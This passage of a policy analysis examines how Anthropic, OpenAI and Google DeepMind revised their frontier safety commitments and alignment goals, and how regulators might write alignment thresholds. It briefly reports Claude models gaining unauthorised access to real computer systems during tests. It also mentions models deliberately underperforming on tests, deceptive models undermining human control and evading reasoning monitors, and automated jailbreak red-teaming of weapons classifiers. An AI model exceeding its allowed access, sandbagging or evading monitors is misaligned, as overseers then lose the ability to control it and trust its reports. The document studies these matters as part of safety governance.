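In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with an "affirmative case", an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The economic theory recommends this change from rule to standard when detailed rules quickly become obsolete.

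The new standard still had a strict rule for cases of doubt, which remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If the company could not show that a model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, which would require stronger safeguards. If it could not secure the model well enough, it would pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic still judged its own argument, but a weak argument was supposed to lead to these restrictions.

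In Version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic went further and stopped listing safeguards for future levels of capability, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic suggests that this argument will probably need things like monitoring and evidence that models do not tend to deceive people. It concedes that one company's view of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

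Version 3.0 also changed who is expected to make the argument. It now mainly recommends that the whole industry do so. Anthropic promises to follow this recommendation, and to delay development if necessary, when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If all its competitors can make strong arguments, it promises to match their overall level of risk reduction. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic could have replaced the lists with arguments and kept its promise to pause, so a reason for replacing the lists is not automatically a reason for narrowing the promise.

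### The threshold for automated research

AI that can do AI research might improve faster than people can test it. Anthropic has had a threshold for this since October 2024, and has changed the definition repeatedly:

| Date | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower threshold: AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Upper threshold: AI can dramatically accelerate progress, to a scale-up of about 1,000× in a year |
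| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much |

The test of a doubled rate is easy to misread because effective compute grows by multiplication. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows 9×. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81×, so doubling the rate of progress means reaching 81× in one year, not 18×.

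The 1,000× figure in the 2025 version came from the same calculation. Anthropic estimated that computing power had been growing by 4.2× a year, efficiency by 2.8×, and the gains from improvements after the main training run by 3×. These multiply to about 35× in a normal year. Doubling the rate of progress squares that to 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×. The 3× estimate was informal. If it had been 2×, a normal year would have been about 24× and the doubled rate about 550×, less than half of 1,225×.

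The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose that effective compute grows by 100× in a year. Progress has more than doubled, to 2.1 times the usual rate, if a normal year brings 9× growth, but it is only 1.3 times the usual rate if a normal year brings 35×. Anthropic gives 9× only as an illustration, and the current threshold has no official baseline, so two people could disagree in good faith about whether the same year qualified.

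The April rewording dealt with a different ambiguity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) referred to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant progress, which is harder to double because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

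Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) also replaced the historical baseline with a hypothetical one, the rate of progress expected if AI were not contributing much. Under this baseline, AI can count as having doubled the rate of progress even if progress is no faster than before. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3× a year without AI, but AI's help keeps it at the usual 9×. Since 9 is 3 squared, a year with AI's help brings as much progress as two years without it.

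In July, Anthropic decided that such a case should not count. It added the comparison with the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models, which in this example would raise the requirement to 81×. It also required that the trend "seems likely to" lead to further acceleration, replacing the April version's "could". Anthropic said the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

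The July change fixes a problem, since AI that keeps progress from slowing is different from AI that makes it explode. But a steady rate of progress is less reassuring for alignment than for forecasting. If progress would have slowed sharply without AI, models are doing much of the research that produces their successors, and people have to trust work they may not be able to check.

The changes also affected how early the threshold gives warning. Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold of an entry-level researcher. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, and Anthropic had admitted two weeks earlier that the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out. The timing looks bad, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that staff were discussing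 something like version 3.0 by January 2025.

The threshold had an effect despite its vagueness. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, the Financial Times reported in November 2026, around the time Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, that the company had activated part of its policy. The threshold had become a standard with numbers in it, since someone has to judge what "double" applies to and why progress sped up.

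### The case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0. He now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had assumed, and that the old ones had begun to distort Anthropic's priorities and its assessment of risk.

Karnofsky does credit the old policy with one partial success. The policy required Anthropic to make it hard for people to bypass its models' safeguards and get help with chemical or biological weapons. This took cooperation from many departments that had other work to do, and he doubts they would have achieved it without a public goal. He believes the goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable.

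The next level, by contrast, would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could either attempt long shots that would probably waste their time or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement did not apply soon.

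Even the achievable security requirements may have drawn effort to the wrong places. Anthropic worked hard on limiting how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller work that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem in employees, who move their effort to whatever their employer measures.

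The effect on risk assessment is more serious. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it might have had to stop development, so everyone involved had a reason to conclude that the model had not. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. His account deserves some weight because such pressure is awkward for an employee to admit.

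He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that a risk is low but also can't show that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help people produce weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone would have little evidence to persuade governments or competitors to follow.

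This is a good argument against detailed promises about problems nobody yet knows how to solve, but a less convincing one for removing the consequences of crossing a threshold. Every milestone that matters puts pressure on whoever judges it, and it stops being a useful milestone if nothing depends on the result. Anthropic could have kept the consequences and let someone else judge whether the threshold had been crossed, though it would have needed to find a reviewer it trusted with that much power.

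### The lost pause commitment

Critics of version 3.0 object mainly that it drops the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, argue that this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a release without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. They do not expect the same reaction to a report that describes a risk as unacceptable and then justifies the release anyway.

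The old promise was weaker than it looked, because it always had an exception. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and lobbied the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if others did not keep up, but under Version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and adds to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

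They came to view the new policy more favorably as they studied it. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind its competitors, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought a pause was very likely. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

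thezvi agrees that it was better to admit the change in advance than to break the promise later, but thinks Anthropic should still pay a price for it. People had decided whether to support the company, or work for it, partly because of what they believed it had promised. Oliver Habryka, a critic whom thezvi quotes at length, reported that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. Thomas disputed some of the criticism but conceded that Anthropic's early wording, and many of its employees' statements, had implied a much firmer commitment. This makes it hard to blame the whole problem on careless readers.

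Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and argued that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. He may be right, but the point of a commitment is to let people know what a company will do when keeping it becomes inconvenient. If a company can set its commitments aside whenever it has a good argument, other people have to predict which arguments it will find persuasive.

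In a second post on the policy, thezvi asks who decides whether an argument is strong. Usually Anthropic does, and a company that badly wants to release a model can probably convince itself that its argument is strong. Thezvi also quotes Chris Painter of METR, who worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. A crude rule can provide that moment even if its threshold is slightly wrong.

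The argument became more complicated in November 2026, when Anthropic reportedly paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. In the spring, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. By 5 December the pause was only five days old, so it was too early to tell whether it would meet those conditions. The pause is also narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release.

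### New knowledge or competition?

Anthropic changed its policy for several reasons, not all of which deserve the same response. One way to separate them is to ask whether a change would still make sense if Anthropic were the only company building advanced AI. If so, Anthropic probably learned something; otherwise, the change is a response to competitors.

| Change | Anthropic's reason | Sensible without competitors? |
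|---|---|---|
| 2024: drops fixed tests | The best tests change too often | Yes |
| 2024: drops the 6× buffer | Nobody can predict it reliably | Yes |
| 2024: tests every six months, not three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | Probably |
| 2025: excludes skilled insiders from a security requirement | They add little to the risks in question | Perhaps |
| 2026: drops lists of future safeguards | Lists are too rigid | Yes |
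| 2026: drops the general promise to pause | Less careful companies would take the lead | No |
| 2026: redefines the research threshold | Discussion exposed ambiguities | Yes |

The change about insiders is hard to classify. Anthropic made it in May 2025, the month the security requirement first took effect. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, rather than from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. That argument is plausible, but a company about to miss the requirement would also have had a strong reason to make it.

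Karnofsky says he saw version 3.0 mainly as a way to fix design flaws. That seems right for the lists of safeguards. But he thinks a pause might be a good idea if Anthropic could be sure the other companies would behave similarly, so his case against the promise to pause depends on competition. Anthropic gave the same reason in the policy.

Anthropic seems to have lost little trust over the changes based on new knowledge. Its critics mostly complained about the pause, and even Habryka called the old policy unworkable. Anthropic made both kinds of change in one rewrite, which made it harder to accept one and reject the other.

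New knowledge should sometimes make a policy stricter, so a company that only ever loosens its policy probably has other reasons for doing so. Anthropic has tightened its policy in some ways. It added a second weapons threshold in 2025, and its new risk reports cover some models that it uses only internally. Other changes are harder to classify. Until May 2026, one threshold for biological and chemical weapons referred to catastrophes "far beyond" COVID-19. It now includes comparable catastrophes, which is stricter, but it applies only if a model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which may be looser.

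### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed course

OpenAI revised its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The revision replaced a broad category called model autonomy with a narrower one for AI that improves itself. It put some alignment problems, such as models deliberately doing badly on tests or undermining safeguards, into research categories that did not yet have thresholds. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception at the time.

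OpenAI's upper threshold for self-improvement uses 2024 as a fixed baseline. One way to cross it is for AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The fixed baseline avoids Anthropic's problem of having to estimate how quickly progress would go without AI. But someone still has to decide what counts as a generation, and 2024 will become a less useful comparison as the field changes.

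In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added thresholds for deceptive models that understood their situation well enough, and were stealthy enough, to undermine human control. The first safeguard was to monitor a model's written reasoning automatically, but the company acknowledged that this would not be enough once models could reason in ways a monitor could not follow. In September 2025 it described these thresholds as exploratory and put more emphasis on safety cases for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, including models for large-scale use inside the company. Like Anthropic, it moved from a particular test of misalignment towards a broader argument, but competition does not seem to have been the reason.

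### Leaving room for change

A milestone's author can plan for revision from the start, but any way of changing a milestone also lets developers hope that it will be relaxed. Suppose that meeting a milestone costs a developer $60 million, and that missing it would delay a product at a cost of $100 million. A developer that is sure the milestone will stand does the work. One that sees a 50% chance that it will be relaxed expects to lose only $50 million by doing nothing, so it waits. In this example, a developer that puts the chance of relaxation above 40% has no incentive to do the work, even if nobody ever changes the milestone.

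An expiry date suits a milestone that names a particular test, since the test may be useless within two years. If the requirement lapses on that date, the developer gains by obstructing its renewal, whereas if the developer's permission lapses, the developer has a reason to help find a better test. The disadvantage of expiry dates is that nobody will make a five-year investment to meet a milestone that expires in one year.

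With a scheduled review, the milestone stays in force until somebody changes it. The old version of Anthropic's policy required the company to re-approve its safeguards at least once a year. A date fixed in advance makes a revision less suspicious, because nobody could have chosen the date to rescue a particular model. But a yearly review may be too slow, since Anthropic revised its research threshold twice in the five months after version 3.0. Events can also trigger reviews. In 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

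Delegated amendment fixes the purpose of a milestone and lets a named person or body change the details. It is quick, and its credibility depends on who has that power. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. An outside body would be more credible, but it would probably be slower and know less about the models.

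Another option is one-way tightening: anyone in charge can make a milestone stricter, but loosening it requires a much harder procedure. Anthropic's promise to "maintain or improve" its protections against weapons misuse works roughly like this. One-way tightening damages credibility less than the other options, but it can keep a bad test in place, and as the weapons threshold shows, people may disagree about which direction is stricter. It also discourages people from setting ambitious milestones. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later changes as a betrayal.

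Limiting the reasons for a change may work better than limiting its direction. A milestone could let its author replace a test that new evidence had discredited, but not relax the requirement because a competitor had ignored it. An outsider could confirm the reason, and the change could apply only to models the developer had not yet started to assess. Under these terms, Anthropic could have dropped the 6× buffer with almost no harm to its reputation.

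Competition may be a good reason to relax a requirement, and a developer that cannot do so legitimately may abandon the whole policy. It is better for the milestone to state from the beginning when competition would justify relaxing it. As thezvi argues, a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. The commitment is then weaker, but people know what they are relying on.

### A comparison from cryptography

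Research can also overtake technical standards in other fields. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standards for cryptography, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are meant to resist quantum computers. In Kaplow's terms, these standards are rules, because they specify exactly which calculations to perform. Their security depends on the assumption that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any computer to solve.

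On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm that one of its internal models had found for some problems of this kind. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but expected the attack to improve. On 3 December, in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its technical standards.

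NIST had an easier question to answer than Anthropic. Cryptographers can estimate how much work the best known attack on a specific system would take, and they can check a published proof. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate how close a model is to being dangerously misaligned. NIST also does not sell the products that depend on its decision, so people have less reason to suspect its motives when it leaves a requirement unchanged.

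The two fields do share a weakness. Confidence in ML-KEM rests partly on years of failed attempts to break it, and someone could still find a better attack, just as a model that has passed every test could still be misaligned. NIST had prepared for this before the new algorithm appeared by approving a signature method that does not use lattices. In 2025 it also chose a backup for ML-KEM based on different mathematics. NIST therefore has alternatives if it ever has to withdraw one of its lattice methods.

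An alignment milestone could have a backup too. For example, it could specify that if researchers discredit its main test, the developer must limit the model to closely supervised use until a new test is ready. The regulator could then admit that the test had failed without having to choose between approving every model and banning them all.

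## What happened when a developer set dated alignment goals for itself?

In February 2026, along with version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of what it hopes to do in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, with target dates. Several of the dates have passed, so the Roadmap gives some evidence about which kinds of wording work.

Missing one of these goals would not stop Anthropic from releasing a model. In its policy, the company describes them as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will openly grade itself. In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says that the goals may change, though it will strive not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out.

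Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that such goals can still get work done. If a company misses a public goal, it is embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed, and the staff responsible get worse performance reviews. He compares this with running five kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his personal record than when trying to beat the world record. When Anthropic chose its goals, it asked whether the people who would do the work thought it was feasible, and when the company might regret having promised it. Karnofsky was optimistic about the result but not confident.

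Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) is an archive of the goals that the company has finished with. It lists four goals as completed and one, the only alignment goal, as retired. Leaving aside a set of policy proposals, the archived goals were:

| Goal | First due | What Anthropic set out to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention | 1 April 2026 | Write an internal report, then set a new goal or announce that it would not | Finished the report on 29 March; set no new goal |
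| "Moonshot" security research | 1 April 2026 | Choose and begin one to three projects | Began two by 2 April; declared the follow-up work complete on 30 September |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Publish the constitution, check training data against it and assess models | Retired the goal on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Find ways around its safeguards at least as well as its bug bounty participants | Declared the goal met on 6 October |

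### Reports and project launches

Some of Anthropic's customers have agreements under which the company doesn't keep their data. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised to finish an internal report on the problem by 1 April and, within six weeks of finishing it, to either publish a new goal or announce that there would not be one. It finished the report three days early and announced on 5 May that there would be no new goal.

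Anthropic did what it had promised, but it could hardly have failed the second step, because declining to set a goal counted as success. The public can't read the report, so outsiders know only that it exists. The work may still have been useful, since Anthropic says the analysis contributed to a major project on data retention for some future models. Anthropic also says its internal processes would keep this project moving without a public date. That may be true, but the project matters more than the report, and only the report had a public deadline.

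The security goal was similarly easy to meet at first, since Anthropic only had to choose some ambitious projects and start them. It chose two. One was a small prototype of how its staff would work under extreme security, for example on isolated networks. The other was a way to prove that an output came from a particular model and not from a version an attacker had altered.

Anthropic then set harder deadlines. It planned to finish the first phase of the prototype project, an inventory of components with estimates of cost and time, by 15 May. Ten days before that date, it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements. This was probably sensible. Karnofsky had worried that the old policy drew effort away from this kind of dull work. But the delay also shows that a deadline is a weak constraint if the company that set it can postpone it by months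 just before it falls due.

In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the prototype project. It had not focused on physical security controls, which were part of the original description. It said it had broadly achieved all of the other project, but renamed it from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because the old name suggested too narrow an approach. Anthropic had built a prototype that ran on real traffic, so the renamed project doesn't look like a failure, but an outsider can't tell how much of the original promise of proof remained.

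The prototype project seems to have changed Anthropic's view of isolated networks. In May, the company doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future. This change of mind may have been the project's most useful result, but a reader who saw only the word "completed" would miss it.

### A test against outside competitors

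One of Anthropic's goals concerned red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations and block help with chemical or biological weapons. It also pays outsiders a bounty for finding jailbreaks, or ways around these safeguards. It aimed to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants together. Success would be assessed in a report, based on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Anthropic was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem.

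Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Eight questions and three generations of classifiers made 24 pairs. The system matched the best human submission in one pair and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. The company declared the goal met almost three months early.

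Luck is a poor explanation for this result. The 24 pairs are not independent, because the same eight questions appear three times each, but the system won at least two of the three pairs on every question. If people and the system were equally good, so that each question was a coin toss, the system would come out ahead on all eight only 1 time in 256.

The wording left Anthropic more room for judgment than one would expect from the numbers. Anthropic had to decide what "more substantial in aggregate" meant, and it chose to compare the best submissions. A different grader might have counted the distinct weaknesses each side found, which could favour a crowd of several hundred people. The original goal also mentioned chemical weapons, but the published comparison covers only the biological classifiers. Neither point makes the result unimpressive, but an outside grader would probably have asked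 about both.

This was nevertheless the best-worded of the four goals. People outside the company set the score to beat, and they had a financial reason to do well. The result was also clear to anyone running the test, because a jailbreak either gets past the classifier or doesn't.

The red-teaming goal, however, concerned people misusing a model rather than alignment, and would have made equal sense for a perfectly obedient model. It also measured how well Anthropic could attack its safeguards, not how well they held. Safeguards help only where somebody has switched them on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had left its biological classifiers off on platforms its contractors used. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, but said that it made other undiscovered problems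 of the same kind more likely. Even a perfect red-teaming system would have missed this problem if it tested only the classifiers.

### The alignment goal, part by part

In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. The alignment goal had three main parts: keeping the public version current, checking training data against it, and assessing whether the models lived up to it.

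The publication part was a rule. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public version of its constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it changed the starting point to the deployment, inside or outside the company, of a model trained on the new text. If staff revised the constitution on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the February wording would arguably require publication by 30 May, and the July wording by 30 August. Anthropic called the change a clarification. A deployment is easier to identify than a "relevant" update, but the new wording can allow more time. The company says it has kept the constitution public and up to date.

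The second part was to check a representative sample of training data and rewards for any egregious inconsistencies with the constitution that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching, and stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample also flagged nothing.

A check that never finds anything may be unnecessary, or it may be missing problems. Suppose Anthropic examined 10,000 random training examples and flagged none. If the check catches every serious inconsistency, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all examples contain one. If it catches only one in ten, that limit rises to 0.3%, which could be many examples in a large dataset. Anthropic could estimate the catch rate by planting bad examples and counting how many the check finds, but it mentions no such test in its October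 update. Anthropic may have been right to drop the check, but its published reason does not establish that.

The third part relied most on judgement. Anthropic planned to use interpretability in its assessments in a way that gave "meaningful signal" beyond what researchers could learn from behaviour alone. It also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were aligned, probably by testing its methods on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. It gave some idea of what "thoroughly" meant by saying that the several limited exercises it had already done were not enough.

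On interpretability, Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards include evidence of this kind. That shows that staff used the methods, but not that they learned anything they would otherwise have missed. On red-teaming, Anthropic said it had tested its arguments and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended". This is its only clear admission that it fell short of the alignment goal, and it concerns the part that would have shown whether its alignment assessments could be trusted.

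Anthropic could have met the entire goal while its models behaved badly, because nearly all of it described the company's own work rather than the models' behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month before the target date, discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed the first three only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through old tests. None of this counted against the goal. Anthropic also mentioned a longer-term aim of making egregious violations of the constitution rare, but limited it to released models in real-world use.

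Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, while it considered which goals work best for alignment. It kept only the 90-day publication rule. This rule is the easiest part of the goal to check but the least related to alignment, since a company can publish a constitution on time and still train a model that doesn't follow it.

None of the five dated goals now in the Roadmap is mainly about alignment, though one on monitoring AI development inside the company would help to detect misbehaving models. Anthropic's policy still says that, once AI can automate research, the company will carry out systematic alignment assessments that include interpretability and red-teaming. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached that threshold. But a footnote says that this part of the policy only summarises plans made elsewhere, and Anthropic has withdrawn the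 most detailed of them.

### Was this learning or lenient marking?

On a charitable reading, Anthropic tried some alignment goals, found that parts of them were not useful, and stopped to think of better ones. It published its reasons and admitted that its red-teaming had fallen short, which a company determined to look successful could have left out. After discovering the problem with the contractors' platforms, it also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company made the same change to its current rating for misalignment, citing the cybersecurity incidents. thezvi, a frequent critic, was at first sceptical of the company's risk reports but now says he was wrong, because they disclose a lot of alarming information that Anthropic could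 have withheld.

The less charitable reading is that Anthropic set the goal, did the work and judged the result itself. Williams and Freund criticize the whole policy on these grounds, saying the company is in effect grading its own homework. They like the Roadmap because its concrete goals make progress easier to assess, but they think Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or money for those goals. Their criticism fits the alignment goal particularly well. Anthropic had promised to try to avoid weakening goals because it couldn't carry them out, and it had not done all the red-teaming. By retiring the whole goal for a different reason, it avoided having to record that part as missed.

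The archive shows no missed goals, which is only weak evidence of lenient grading. Anthropic had high confidence in the two easy goals and moderate confidence in the red-teaming goal and the interpretability part of the alignment goal. If "high" means 90%, "moderate" means 65%, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of meeting all four is about 34%, so an honest grader would have a perfect record about one time in three. Anthropic deserves some credit for stating its confidence, but numerical probabilities would let outsiders check how accurate those judgments are over a longer series of goals.

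Outsiders would need a more detailed record to tell the two readings apart. For the red-teaming shortfall, it would show how many exercises Anthropic had planned, how many it completed, and when it decided to stop. The shortfall reflects learning if staff stopped in June because the early exercises taught them little, but it is a missed goal if they were still trying in September and ran out of time. The record should also show whether Anthropic chose each measure of success before it saw the results, and whether it met each goal on time. For the policy proposals, due on 1 July, the archive records only that Anthropic had completed them "by July 8th".

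Some of this may appear by February 2027, when Anthropic's next Risk Report is due. The company's policy allows at most six months between reports, and the last one came out in August. Each report must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. It would be a good sign if Anthropic described the red-teaming as a missed goal and explained why. A harder replacement goal with a clearer test would support the charitable reading, while another list of things for staff to do, or no new goal at all, would support the other.

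An outside grader would help more than any of these records. METR caught the miscounted survey response in Anthropic's first Risk Report, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found the evidence inadequate after allowing for Anthropic's planned corrections. The policy doesn't specifically assign an outside reviewer to grade the Roadmap. Anthropic comes closer to this in its yearly self-assessment, the *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust already receives the unredacted Roadmap, so it could also comment on the Roadmap's grades.

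Anthropic has since set itself another dated test. On 30 November it announced a six-week release pause, but Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Much more depends on this judgement than on any goal in the Roadmap. The test is also a standard that Anthropic itself will apply, so outsiders will find the decision hard to assess unless the company explains what progress it was looking for.

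### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI set itself a far more ambitious goal, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, for use over the four years.

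OpenAI set a clear date for the goal but did not list the core challenges or name anyone to judge the result. It did say that success would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. That made the goal a standard with thousands of possible judges, who disagree about what a solution would look like and have no procedure for reaching a verdict.

Failure would have been easier to recognise than success. If most alignment researchers still said in July 2027 that the problem was open, OpenAI could hardly claim to have convinced them. In January 2026, Leike himself titled an essay *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. But even if researchers had agreed that the problem was solved, they might have been wrong, because nobody could yet have tested the solution on a superintelligent model.

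The team ended before anyone had to face this question. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received its promised share.

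The promise of computing power was the closest thing to a rule in the announcement, but it was weaker than it sounded. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI also set no yearly minimum, so it could give the team very little at first without clearly breaking the promise. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping it, so they learned of the problem only when former employees spoke up.

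Anthropic's goals were much smaller, and most were due in less than a year. As a result, anyone can see that its alignment goal lapsed and read the company's explanation. OpenAI could have set interim goals too. For example, it could have named some alignment tasks that its automated researcher should manage by July 2024, and published how much computing power the team had used by then. Outsiders could then have judged its progress after one year instead of four.

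## How should regulators write alignment thresholds?

An alignment threshold is the legal form of an alignment milestone. It is the level of alignment that a developer has to demonstrate before the law lets it build, use or release a model. Anthropic could retire its own alignment goal because little more than its reputation depended on it, but a regulator's requirement has to hold even when the company disagrees, perhaps in court, and perhaps after it has spent heavily on the model.

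None of the many numbers in the main AI safety laws measures alignment. Most of them set which companies the law covers, how bad a disaster has to be to count, or how quickly somebody must report it.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues make the fullest argument about the form requirements should take. They recommend that policymakers start mainly with high-level principles (standards, in Kaplow's sense), have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build regulators' expertise. They think the approach should probably become more rule-based over time, though some requirements could be rules from the start.

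They are cautious partly because of examples like a rule requiring developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. A legislator in 2022 could have thought this a sensible alignment requirement, and an inspector could have checked it easily. But people sometimes prefer flattery to the truth, and a developer that found a better method would still have had to use the old one by law.

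The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
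- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules. Most of the assumptions still look reasonable in late 2026. The hardest one to accept for alignment is that regulators are better at assessing practices than at writing rules. This is often true. METR, for example, could see what was wrong with Anthropic's staff survey without having a perfect survey of its own. But after reviewing the sabotage report, METR was unsure whether the model could hide dangerous goals. A regulator with less expertise would probably have taken the company's word for it.

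The approach therefore works only with close oversight and a capable regulator. If a legislature passes a principle but does not pay for anyone to apply it, developers in effect regulate themselves, and a few crude rules might do more good. The problem that Kotowski and colleagues found with large banks applies here too, so the regulator should apply the principle before training begins, while the safer choice is still affordable.

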